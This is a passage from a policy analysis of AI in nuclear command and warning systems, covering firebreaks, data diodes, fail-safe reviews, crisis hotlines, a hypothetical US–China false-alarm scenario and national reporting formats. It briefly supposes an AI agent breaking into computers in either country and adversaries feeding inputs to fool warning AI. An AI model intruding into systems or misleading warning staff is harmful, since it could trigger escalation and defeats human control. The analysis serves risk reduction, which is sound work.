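The Arms Control Association proposed several such limits in July 2026. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient. Under the proposal, states would add "firebreaks" to their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use or escalation that a person had not approved. They would also physically disconnect AI warning tools from launch authority, keep AI from selecting nuclear targets, and report regularly to a body of government experts.

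To build the air gap that the Future of Life Institute's framework proposes, a state would ensure that its warning software and launch controls shared no cables, wireless connections or maintenance laptops. An air gap would not have prevented the bomber alert of 1980, because a controller acted on what a screen showed. Each state should therefore also list the steps its staff may take before an alarm is confirmed, and include only steps they can reverse. Crews could start a bomber's engines, for example, but even this carries some risk, because an adversary might see the preparations and begin its own.

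The separation should extend to organisations. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the command that judges whether an attack is under way separate from the one that would respond. They admitted there had been little formal study of the question, but nobody they consulted disagreed. An AI tool that assessed an attack and recommended a response on the same screen would undo that separation.

**One-way links.** AI tools that need live data could receive it through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, a light source at one end of an optical fibre sends data to a detector at the other. A state could place a diode between its sensors and an AI tool, so that a hacker who broke into the tool could not use the link to alter the sensor data. It could place another between the live warning system and the computers used for tests. This might have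 prevented the 1979 alarm, because testers could have received live data but not sent simulated attacks back. NORAD later did something similar by building a test centre physically and electrically separate from its headquarters.

A diode cannot filter out bad data, and the sender gets no acknowledgement, so the receiving system has to detect missing or damaged messages itself.

**A declaration could bar AI from selecting targets during a war.** Kimball's rule covers both war plans and changes to targets after nuclear weapons have been used. Lin considers AI less risky for planning before a conflict, when people have time to review the results, than for choosing targets in real time. A state could freeze its approved target list when a conflict starts and disconnect any software that proposes additions. A named officer would then have to justify each change using the underlying intelligence.

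The United States would probably object. Hays notes that adaptive planning is one of the five functions the Pentagon assigns to NC3, and Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI is now "integral" to the command's mission. Military planners could also argue that weapons aimed using old target lists might hit empty silos or newly crowded cities. A narrower rule that let AI flag targets for removal during a war, but not propose new ones, would answer part of this objection.

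### Nuclear weapons on vehicles without crews

A crew can refuse an order, notice that something is wrong or, in a bomber, turn back. The ban on autonomous nuclear weapons that Su and colleagues suggest would preserve this last human check, but a ban on all uncrewed nuclear weapons would be too broad, because every ballistic missile is uncrewed. A nuclear drone differs from a missile in how much it could do between the human order and the explosion. A long-range missile flies for about 30 minutes to a target that people chose, while a drone could patrol for weeks, wait near a coast or search for a target.

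Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, is the hard case because it could be difficult to recall. Putin announced in 2018 that it could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. A war might end during such a journey, which could take days, but radio signals barely penetrate seawater.

A declaration could define the ban by what the vehicle does:

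> We will not place nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that patrol or wait while armed, or that can choose or change their targets.

Russia could keep Poseidon under this wording if the drone stayed on its parent submarine until the president ordered an attack on a specific target. Russia would have to give up any plan to station armed drones off an enemy's coast. A stricter version would require the drone to disarm unless it received a fresh human order during a long journey. Russia would probably refuse, since an enemy could defeat the weapon by jamming the signal. States are more likely to sign the narrower clause, which would also stop other countries from putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or boats on patrol while few, if any, have done so. Outsiders would struggle to check what a drone's software can do.

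### Fail-safe reviews

The failures of 1979 and 1980 came from a test program, a filler message and a cheap chip, which few people were watching. A fail-safe review is a search for such weaknesses before they cause an alarm. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. It began another in 2022, after Congress called for an independent examination of the safety, security and reliability of its nuclear weapons and its command and warning systems. ChatGPT appeared late that year, so any conclusions the reviewers reached about AI would need regular updates.

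Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network proposes that reviews covering AI should check whether anyone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether responsibility remains clear, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. States would repeat the reviews as the technology changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and staging attacks on both the software and its users. It also recommends measuring how often a model invents information when given data similar to what it would handle in service.

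The accidents suggest further tests. Reviewers could feed a simulated attack into a copy of the warning system and see whether an AI tool recognises it as a simulation. They could also switch the AI off during an exercise to see whether staff can still do the work, which would test what Lin calls separability. A state using AI in warning should log every output that turns out to be wrong and every one that staff reject, and reviewers should check these logs. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data produced by its own computers and communications equipment, and its officials could only estimate that this happened two or three times a year.

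The reviewers must be independent of the command they examine. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that defence officials tended to blame the false alarms on chips or individuals and were reluctant to admit organisational failings. The Federation of American Scientists would have Strategic Command help apply its framework, which makes sense for routine testing but would not be independent enough for a fail-safe review.

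The full results would go only to the head of government, the defence minister and legislators with security clearance, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. Other states could receive the date of the review, the subjects it covered and a statement that the government had acted on the findings. Hart and Goldwater disclosed more than this. They wrote a classified and an unclassified report, and four months after the alarms the public version gave the cause, the number of conferences and the main repairs. A declaration could ask every signatory to publish a similar summary after each review and each serious false alarm.

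### More time, and whether AI provides it

The most direct way to gain time is for states to stop planning to launch before an incoming attack lands. Kimball wants states to move away from prompt retaliation. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would have less need to launch on warning, though he does not take a position on eliminating them. Gryazin recommends de-alerting, which means making missiles take longer to prepare for launch, for example by storing warheads separately.

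De-alerting can backfire if done badly. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated that cutting American and Russian alert forces to about 500 warheads each would not make Russia's missiles significantly less vulnerable to a first strike, so Russia would still have a reason to launch on warning. Podvig also argued that verified de-alerting could make an accident more likely. One plausible reason is that in a crisis, each side would see the other putting its weapons back on alert. Podvig proposed instead that both countries keep all their forces at low readiness without revealing their exact status. The force numbers are twenty years old. Other states could not check whether a country was keeping its forces at low readiness, but either government could adopt the measure alone.

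Warning software could also slow down when its inputs look wrong. Nazir and Imtiaz call this "default-to-delay" in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Under such a rule, the random missile counts of 1980 would have triggered a demand for more evidence instead of a bomber alert. But an attacker could deliberately send strange data to delay a response. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry in 1980, asking whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. A state that can retaliate after absorbing an attack can tolerate this risk better than one that depends on launching first.

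AI in warning systems could also give leaders more time to decide by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and other data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lin adds that it could resolve conflicting signals faster. AI could reduce false alarms as well. In the invented example, cutting both sensors' false-alarm rates tenfold would raise the chance that a confirmed alarm is real from 50% to 99%. A ban on all AI in warning would rule out this improvement.

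However, if just 1% of the first sensor's false alarms also fooled the second, the figure would fall back to about 50%. Shared errors matter more as the sensors improve. Developers also have no data from a real nuclear attack to train or test a model on, so they must use simulations, and a model trained on simulated attacks may be especially likely to mistake one like that of 1979 for a real attack. Rare natural events cause a similar problem. Russia has recorded many misleading reflections since 1983, but a new satellite or model can still encounter conditions that its designers never recorded.

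Processing warning data faster does not guarantee that leaders will take more time to decide. Podvig argued in 2006 that improving Russia's early-warning system could increase the danger of an accident, because launch on warning depends on such a system. Leaders who trust their warning system more may be more willing to act on it, and automation bias would add to this effect.

States could keep much of the benefit by limiting what AI may do with an alarm. A model could look for evidence that an alarm is false and present it to the staff, but a model's output indicating a real attack would not count as confirmation. A model might have pointed out the position of the sun in 1983 or the missing satellite data in 1979. It could also wrongly dismiss a real attack, so people would still have to examine the original evidence. Governments would then need rules for the time AI saves in processing,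 for example that staff use it to question the warning and that the deadline for a decision is no earlier than before.

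## Hotlines, notifications and rules of conduct

In June 1980, a faulty chip caused a false alarm, and American bomber crews started their engines. Anyone watching the bases could have mistaken this for preparations to attack. A state may therefore need to explain itself to a rival even after catching its own error. Governments have made agreements for this purpose since 1963, along with others to keep their forces from provoking each other by accident. A declaration on AI would probably rely on the same tools, so their track record is useful evidence.

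### Links between capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The Soviet Union and the United States set up a teleprinter hotline the following year. Each government wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hurried mistranslation, and operators sent test messages every hour. The 1963 memorandum obliged each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require the leader to reply.

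The hotline was useful in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, when Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. The Soviet navy could see the aircraft and check that they did nothing else. The hotline was less useful in December 1979, when President Carter protested against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter concluded that he was lying.

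A lesser-known agreement from 1971 is closer to what a declaration on AI would need. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, whenever this "could create a risk" of nuclear war. The agreement would arguably cover an AI tool that reported missiles that did not exist. But each government decides for itself whether there was a risk. After the American false alarm of November 1979 became public, Brezhnev wrote to Carter about the danger of such errors, and the US government rejected the complaint.

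In 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. Their technical teams would exchange information about malicious software, a secure telephone line would connect senior security officials, and the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry urgent questions about attacks. These centres, which opened in 1988, are staffed around the clock and already handled arms control notifications. The Obama administration reportedly used this route in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The message arrived, but Russia kept denying that it had interfered. A channel for AI incidents would have the same weakness, because a government can deny that a piece of software was its own.

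### Giving notice in advance

Since 1988 the United States and Russia have had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and impact area. These notices reveal little, because the other side's satellites would see the launch anyway. The rule has also outlasted better-known agreements. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices.

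A notice is useful only if it reaches the people who operate the warning systems. In January 1995 Norway launched a large scientific rocket, having told Russia and other countries weeks earlier. The Russian government did not pass the notice on to its radar crews, who saw what looked like a submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Analysts disagree about how dangerous this was. Any new agreement should nonetheless name the warning centre, as well as the foreign ministry, as a recipient of notices.

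A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to announce ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had a military hotline, yet Pakistan complained that India had not promptly told it what had happened. India publicly admitted the accident only two days later, blaming a "technical malfunction". Five months later it dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

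The Vienna Document, which Gryazin takes as a model, dates from 1990 and has broader rules. Its members exchange military information every year and must announce exercises with at least 9,000 troops 42 days ahead. Larger exercises are open to foreign observers. A member worried about unusual activity can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. Exercises of any size are exempt from the 42 days' notice if the troops involved are not told in advance either, and Russia used this exception heavily. In February 2022 Ukraine demanded an explanation for the Russian forces on its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. The document could not stop the attack, but Russia's refusal to explain was a warning.

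### Rules for forces that meet

Behavioural arms control limits what forces do rather than which weapons a state may own. The best example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after collisions between their ships. It forbids captains to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, requires ships on surveillance to keep a safe distance, and provides signals for announcing a manoeuvre. Officers from the two navies meet every year to review complaints. They can compare photographs and radar tracks, so neither navy has to inspect the inside of the other's ships.

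The agreement made accidents less likely but did not prevent deliberate provocation. In 1988 two Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to sail there. In 2016 Russian aircraft flew very close to an American destroyer in the Baltic.

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities extended this approach to forces on land and in the air. It covers accidental border crossings, harmful use of lasers, disruption of operations in areas both sides have marked for special caution, and interference with command and control networks that could injure people or damage equipment. The provision on networks is a useful precedent for a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, since Moscow and Washington accepted the principle before hacking was a major threat to either. But it is unclear whether the wording would cover an intruder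 who only read or altered data. Little is publicly known about how the agreement has worked in practice, so it provides much weaker evidence that such rules work than the incidents-at-sea agreement does.

### When nobody picks up

The United States has had more trouble reaching China in a crisis. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would take a call. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defense minister, and China refused.

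Hotlines can go unused for political rather than technical reasons. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since. Chinese analysts have long objected that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks close to China. This objection has some force for ship and aircraft patrols, which are deliberate, but much less for false alarms caused by a failed warning computer, which are accidental.

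Contacts between China and the United States improved during 2026. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, its fourth meeting according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Later that month, naval officers reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The governments are also drafting a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress has been slow because US administration officials disagree among themselves.

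### The US–China AI dialogue

The first official US–China talks on AI risks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Biden and Xi still issued their statement on human control that November. The newspaper describes the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but that goes well beyond what the statement says.

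The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, alarmed both governments. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China counts this as the first meeting of the new dialogue. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

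The U.S. and Chinese governments did not say what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the U.S. statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese statement to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear systems. The wording could cover a failure in a nuclear warning tool, but it does not oblige either government to report one.

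On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said they were still establishing the direct channel. The next meeting was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, but it is unclear whether it took place. The two sides have met at least once, and there is no sign yet that anyone has used the channel.

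Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the arrangement should count as a confidence-building measure, not arms control, since it limits neither country's AI and has no verification. That standard is fair, but the channel is still weaker in one respect than older measures such as the 1971 agreement, under which a government at least knows that it must report interference with its warning systems.

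Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described different incidents that the channel might handle. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Because both kinds of incident would usually begin in a company, Triolo thought each government must first require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for sharing those reports, he thought. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

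The present arrangement is poorly suited to that because a finance ministry and a vice premier responsible for trade run the dialogue, and neither commands a warning centre. A quarrel over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the talks. It would be better to use the AI channel for civilian incidents and the military crisis channel for anything involving nuclear forces. Duty officers on each channel would have a standing instruction to copy messages to the other. If the three-way dialogue on nuclear risks that the United States, China and Russia promised in November meets, it could settle the wording of that instruction.

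### Adapting the older measures to AI

In 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology drew up a list of confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command, more than three years before the United States and China agreed on an incident channel. Since then, governments have mostly adopted measures that commit them to talk, and have been slower to accept duties that another state could catch them breaking.

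| Measure | Earlier model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | 1971 agreement; 2013 cyber link | The United States and China have agreed to set one up |
| Exchange of national principles | Vienna Document | Several states have published statements, without a regular exchange |
| Glossary of AI terms | The P5's nuclear glossary | Experts have proposed shared definitions |
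| Notice of exercises with autonomous systems | Vienna Document; missile launch notices | No agreement announced |
| Conduct of uncrewed vehicles near nuclear forces | 1972 and 1989 agreements | No agreement announced |

**National principles and a glossary** belong together. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" jointly, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Jiang made the proposal in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has adopted it. Russia dislikes undefined terms, which is another reason to begin with practical ones. The first entries could be "AI incident", "false warning", "autonomous vehicle" and "NC3", which China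 and the United States already use differently. Diplomats should write each entry in English, Chinese and Russian at the same time, with an example of what it covers and an example of what it does not.

States could then exchange their principles once a year under the same headings, such as which decisions people make and what staff do when software fails. They could also send each other written questions. A government that changed its wording, as the United States did between 2022 and 2026, would have to explain why, though the exchange would not prove that any state followed its principles.

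**Notice of exercises** needs a different threshold from the Vienna Document's 9,000 troops. A test with 500 drones and 20 operators would fall well below that number, yet it might look far more threatening than an infantry exercise. States could be required to give notice of any exercise in which uncrewed craft operate without continuous human control within an agreed distance of another signatory's territory or nuclear bases. The notice would give the dates, the area, the number and type of vehicles, and the telephone number of an officer who can stop the exercise, but no information about the software. For a surprise exercise, the state would send the notice when the first vehicle set off, which would close the loophole Russia used.

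A state can also use notice of an exercise as cover for preparing an attack. Russia, for example, described its build-up before the invasion of Ukraine as exercises. Warning staff should therefore treat an announced exercise as only one possible explanation for what they see, and software should not filter out the vehicles involved.

**Uncrewed vehicles** have already caused incidents between nuclear-armed states. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In 2023 a Russian fighter damaged an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, and the US military brought it down in the water. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. No crew was at risk in either case, which probably helped both sides stay calm but may also have made it easier to interfere with the drones.

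The 1972 rules assume that a captain can read a signal and respond. A vehicle that has lost contact with its operator can do so only if its designers planned for it. Near nuclear forces, the rules could read:

> We will not use uncrewed vehicles to simulate attacks on another signatory's nuclear forces or warning sites, or to obstruct their movements. Each vehicle operating near them will leave the area if it loses contact with its operators.

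A fixed exclusion zone for drones would work around a missile field or a radar, because their positions are well known. It would not work around a submarine on patrol, because the owner would have to reveal where the submarine was. States could instead protect the waters outside submarine bases. A navy that wants to use drones to follow an enemy's submarines from port would object, so this may be the hardest clause here to negotiate. But it would be among the easiest to monitor, because the state that owns the base or submarine could film a drone circling it and present the recording at an annual meeting, without knowing anything about the drone's code.

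The rules would bind only the states that accept them, and other states could still attack a nuclear power's bombers. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used small drones to strike bombers at Russian air bases. A nuclear-armed state that sees drones over its bombers therefore cannot assume that a rival nuclear power sent them, which is another reason to have a hotline between the two.

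### A false alarm during a crisis

Suppose American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan, and an AI tool in the American warning network mistakes the heat of several industrial fires for missile launches in western China. Suppose also that the two countries have set up crisis centres like the ones that connect Washington and Moscow, which they have not yet done in reality. The times are invented.

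| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The tool reports six launches; a controller orders bomber crews at two bases to start their engines |
| 14:04 | Separate software, working from the original satellite data, finds no missiles |
| 14:08 | The NORAD commander judges the warning false and tells Strategic Command |
| 14:10 | Strategic Command fills in a form that the president approved in advance and sends it to the American crisis centre |
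| 14:13 | The American centre sends it to the Chinese centre, whose duty officer acknowledges it and passes it to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's forces |
| 14:20 | The bomber crews shut down their engines |
| 14:45 | The American centre sends a second message |

The form matters because officials would otherwise spend those minutes arguing over wording. The first message could read:

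> At 14:00 we received a false warning of a missile attack. We are investigating the cause. Bomber crews at two bases started their engines. They will shut them down by 14:20, and no bomber will take off. We have not ordered the use of nuclear weapons. Please acknowledge. We will write again at 14:45.

The notification describes only what China might have seen for itself. It does not identify the sensor, the AI model, the type of fire that the model misclassified or the evidence that exposed the mistake, since an enemy could use any of these to trigger another false alarm or hide a real launch. It also leaves out whether the tool is still running, because if part of the warning network were switched off, disclosing that would show China when an attack was least likely to be noticed.

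Officials should choose the entry for the cause from a short list. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* suggests that a hotline could let them say whether an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. At 14:13 the Americans can honestly choose only "still under investigation", because they cannot yet rule out that somebody tampered with the tool, perhaps on China's orders. If they wrote "accident" and found an intruder an hour later, China would have less reason to believe their next message. India's change of explanation in 2022 also shows the risk of naming a cause too early.

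China might doubt the message even if it were true. A government preparing a surprise attack would want to explain away its preparations, and it could blame a software fault, which outsiders can hardly check. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10% chance that the bombers are preparing to attack. If an attacker would be just as likely to send the message as an honest government, their estimate should still be 10% after they receive it.

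The promise to shut down the engines is more useful, because an attacker would lose time by keeping it. If 95% of honest governments would do so on schedule, but only 10% of attackers, then once China has seen the engines stop, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.012, or about 1%.

These numbers are also invented, but Johnson's 1967 message was convincing for the same reason. Every incident message should therefore describe at least one action that the receiver can observe and that would put an attacker at a disadvantage. If China cannot see the bases in time, the message loses most of its value.

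Chinese officers may also disbelieve the message for more ordinary reasons. They may suspect that a hacker wrote it, so the centres need authentication codes that they test daily. Voice calls would be a poor choice because software can now imitate a leader convincingly. Before the message arrived, China's own warning software might have counted the running engines as evidence of an attack and told its leaders that one was highly probable. If Washington had blamed software for two incidents the month before, Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington was testing China's reactions.

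Sending the message has a cost as well. If China had noticed nothing, the United States would have revealed an alert and a weakness in its warning system for no benefit. A duty to report every AI error would therefore fail, because states would ignore it. The duty should begin when a false warning changes the readiness of nuclear forces, since a rival might see that. A declaration could put it this way:

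> We will immediately tell the states concerned if a false warning or an AI malfunction has changed the readiness of our nuclear forces. Each of us will keep a crisis centre staffed at all hours, acknowledge every message within ten minutes, and keep the channel open during political disputes.

The duty to acknowledge messages fills a gap in the 1963 memorandum without forcing a leader to talk. China has the worst record of answering and might resist the promise to keep the channel open. A daily test message would show within hours whether a state was keeping that promise, so a failure to answer would come to light in ordinary times rather than during a crisis.

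## Public records, national reports and review meetings

Crisis messages would be rare, so other governments would usually have to judge a state's use of AI from what it publishes. So far, only the United States publishes much.

### What outsiders can see today

The clearest evidence that a nuclear organisation uses AI comes from its own commander. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), told a House subcommittee in a written statement on 17 March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball also quotes him as saying that they help staff interpret "vast data streams". Correll testified to a Senate committee nine days later, according to the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called. In October 2024 the previous commander said that AI provides a "decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and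 nuclear capabilities.

This partly settles the experts' disagreement about whether integration had begun. Correll's statement shows that the headquarters for American nuclear forces relies on AI, but not which tasks it uses AI for. Strategic Command also does non-nuclear work, such as electronic warfare, and Correll linked the remark to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. The remark is equally consistent with an analyst using a chatbot to summarise foreign newspapers and with a model filtering missile warnings.

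*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in the AGORA database, contains the full text of the policy on AI and nuclear weapons that Congress adopted for 2025. Congress sees opportunities to use AI to secure strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and model how stockpiled weapons work. It also states that AI should not compromise the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. This suggests that Congress expects AI in warning and planning and is more protective of the last steps before a launch. The section does not require anyone to tell Congress where the military uses AI.

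Budgets give limited information about AI. A budget line can show that the Pentagon is paying for a new warning satellite, but AI may be a small part of the ground software and have no line of its own. Congress also receives a regular report on nuclear forces and their command system, with cost estimates. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, would require this report every four years instead of every two. The estimates would cover the period of the Pentagon's current spending plan, normally five years, instead of ten years. It is unclear whether these changes became law.

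Two other proposals for the same bill would produce more information. One would set up a Pentagon programme to report, track and analyse AI incidents, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the other would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Both proposals concern the military in general.

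For Russia and China, outsiders depend largely on what officials and military experts write. The Observer Research Foundation reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, which sorts this writing by function:

| Function | American sources | Chinese sources | Russian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A need for better warning and attack assessment | The importance of better strategic warning | Faster detection of threats and prediction of damage |
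| Command and control | A need for advanced decision support and integrated planning | A major area of interest for military AI | AI already supports daily decisions and combat management; it could help plan retaliation |
| Targeting | AI could improve targeting | AI could improve targeting and missile guidance | Radars need to recognise targets, which older AI does poorly |

Only the Russian sources describe AI as already in use. This does not show that Russia is ahead, because the comparison covers what people write, not what their militaries have installed. A Russian officer may exaggerate, and a Chinese expert may be describing an ambition. Some Chinese strategists have warned against trusting AI too much, which could mean that their military is cautious or that it is moving fast enough to worry them.

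Britain and France have published little, although parliament in each country can question the government. Britain's 2022 strategy allows for AI in nuclear systems but names no use, and France's 2026 report refers to its earlier commitment, according to the Arms Control Association. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon. This judgement is reasonable but indirect, because it rests on India's tradition of political control and its young defence AI industry. Pakistan has published a principle but no details, and Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons.

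More public documents describe AI in the nuclear forces of the United States than in those of any other state, mostly because its legislature asks more questions. The number of documents is therefore a poor measure of how much AI each state uses. This uneven disclosure is the main argument for a reporting duty, and also the main reason some states would resist one. China has long argued that a country with a smaller arsenal has more to lose from openness, and its officials would probably say the same about AI.

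### Seven questions a state could answer

In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly asked nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies and to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily, but it suggested no format. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, would go further and require military officials to report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations and on what they have done to reduce the risks. A declaration should set the questions for governments to answer, because governments that choose their own headings will probably write briefly about principles.

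It first has to say which software counts. The House wording is a good start because it covers AI that only influences a decision. "Materially" is as open to interpretation as "critical" in the 2022 commitment, though. It would be better to ask where the output goes:

> A report covers any software that was trained on data and whose output reaches a person who assesses a nuclear attack, prepares options for nuclear use, or decides on those options. It also covers any software, whether or not it was trained on data, that could send or carry out a launch order without a further human decision.

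The second sentence is needed because an automatic launch system doesn't have to use AI in the modern sense. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic Dead Hand in the 1980s, and they could have built it from simple rules.

The report itself could be two pages long. The answers below come from an imaginary state:

| Question | Possible answer | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions use AI? | Warning: on trial. Attack assessment and drafting of options: in use. | Models, suppliers, sensors |
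| Which functions exclude it, and under what rule? | Target selection during a war, and sending and carrying out orders. The defence minister's order dates from March 2026. | The text of the order |
| Who can override or disregard AI output? | The senior officer on duty at each centre, without permission from above. | Names and locations |
| What confirms a warning of attack? | Two kinds of sensor, through separate software. An AI assessment does not count. | Thresholds and error rates |
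| When was the last fail-safe review, and what did it cover? | June 2026: warning and planning software. The government has acted on most of the findings. | The weaknesses |
| Has a false warning or an AI fault changed the readiness of nuclear forces since the last report? | Once. We informed two states that day. | The technical cause |
| What has changed since the last report? | AI for attack assessment went from trial to regular use. | Plans for further changes |

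The first answer is the most sensitive. An enemy that knows a state uses AI to assess attacks has a reason to look for inputs that would fool the AI. But a competent enemy already assumes the state uses it, and the American commander has come close to saying so publicly. The problem is more serious for a state with a small force. If Pakistan had only one warning centre, for example, any answer about its warning software would describe that specific centre.

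States should therefore be allowed to withhold information about any function, but they should have to write "withheld" in the report so that readers can see which questions a government declined to answer. If a state reported that it excluded AI from target selection and then wrote "withheld" two years later, other governments would know to ask about the change.

The question about exclusions, meaning the functions a government has kept free of AI, probably matters most. No nuclear-armed state has yet named these functions in public. Some would be easy to disclose. For example, a state that already relies on two crew members to authenticate an order loses nothing by reporting that it uses no AI for this step.

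### The record of the existing meetings

Five sets of meetings could in principle discuss such reports:

| Body | Who takes part | What it may do | Results on nuclear uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review conferences | The treaty's parties, so not India, Pakistan or Israel | Review the treaty, normally every five years, and receive national reports | No agreed outcome in 2015, 2022 or 2026; some reports mention human control |
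| P5 process | The five nuclear-weapon states | Hold private talks on subjects all five accept | No joint text on AI |
| Military AI summits | Governments that choose to attend | Endorse voluntary texts | A sentence on human control in 2024 |
| Geneva informal exchanges | Any UN member or observer state, with companies, academics and others | Share views for three days | No consensus on measures |
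| UNIDIR's centre and forum | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Research, dialogue and training | No reporting role so far |

NPT review conferences have failed for reasons that have little to do with AI. In 2015 the parties could not agree on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the final text over references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had seized. Kimball says that in 2026 the treaty's five nuclear powers had every passage removed that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, and the conference still ended without consensus. If a review of AI reports also required consensus, an unrelated dispute could block it.

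However, states can file reports without anyone's agreement. The United States, Russia and France all mentioned human control in their reports to the 2026 conference, and those statements still stand even though the conference failed. The NPT therefore works better for submitting reports than for judging them.

In 2025 Japan led a resolution through the General Assembly that called for a regular process in which nuclear-weapon states explain their national reports openly and take questions from other states and from civil society. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 147 to 5, with 26 abstentions. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted the next resolution in the series by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press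 (2026). These resolutions cover many other subjects, including disarmament and North Korea, so the votes do not show what each government thinks of being questioned about its report. Still, at least four of the five states that would have to answer questions did not vote for the latest text, which is a poor sign.

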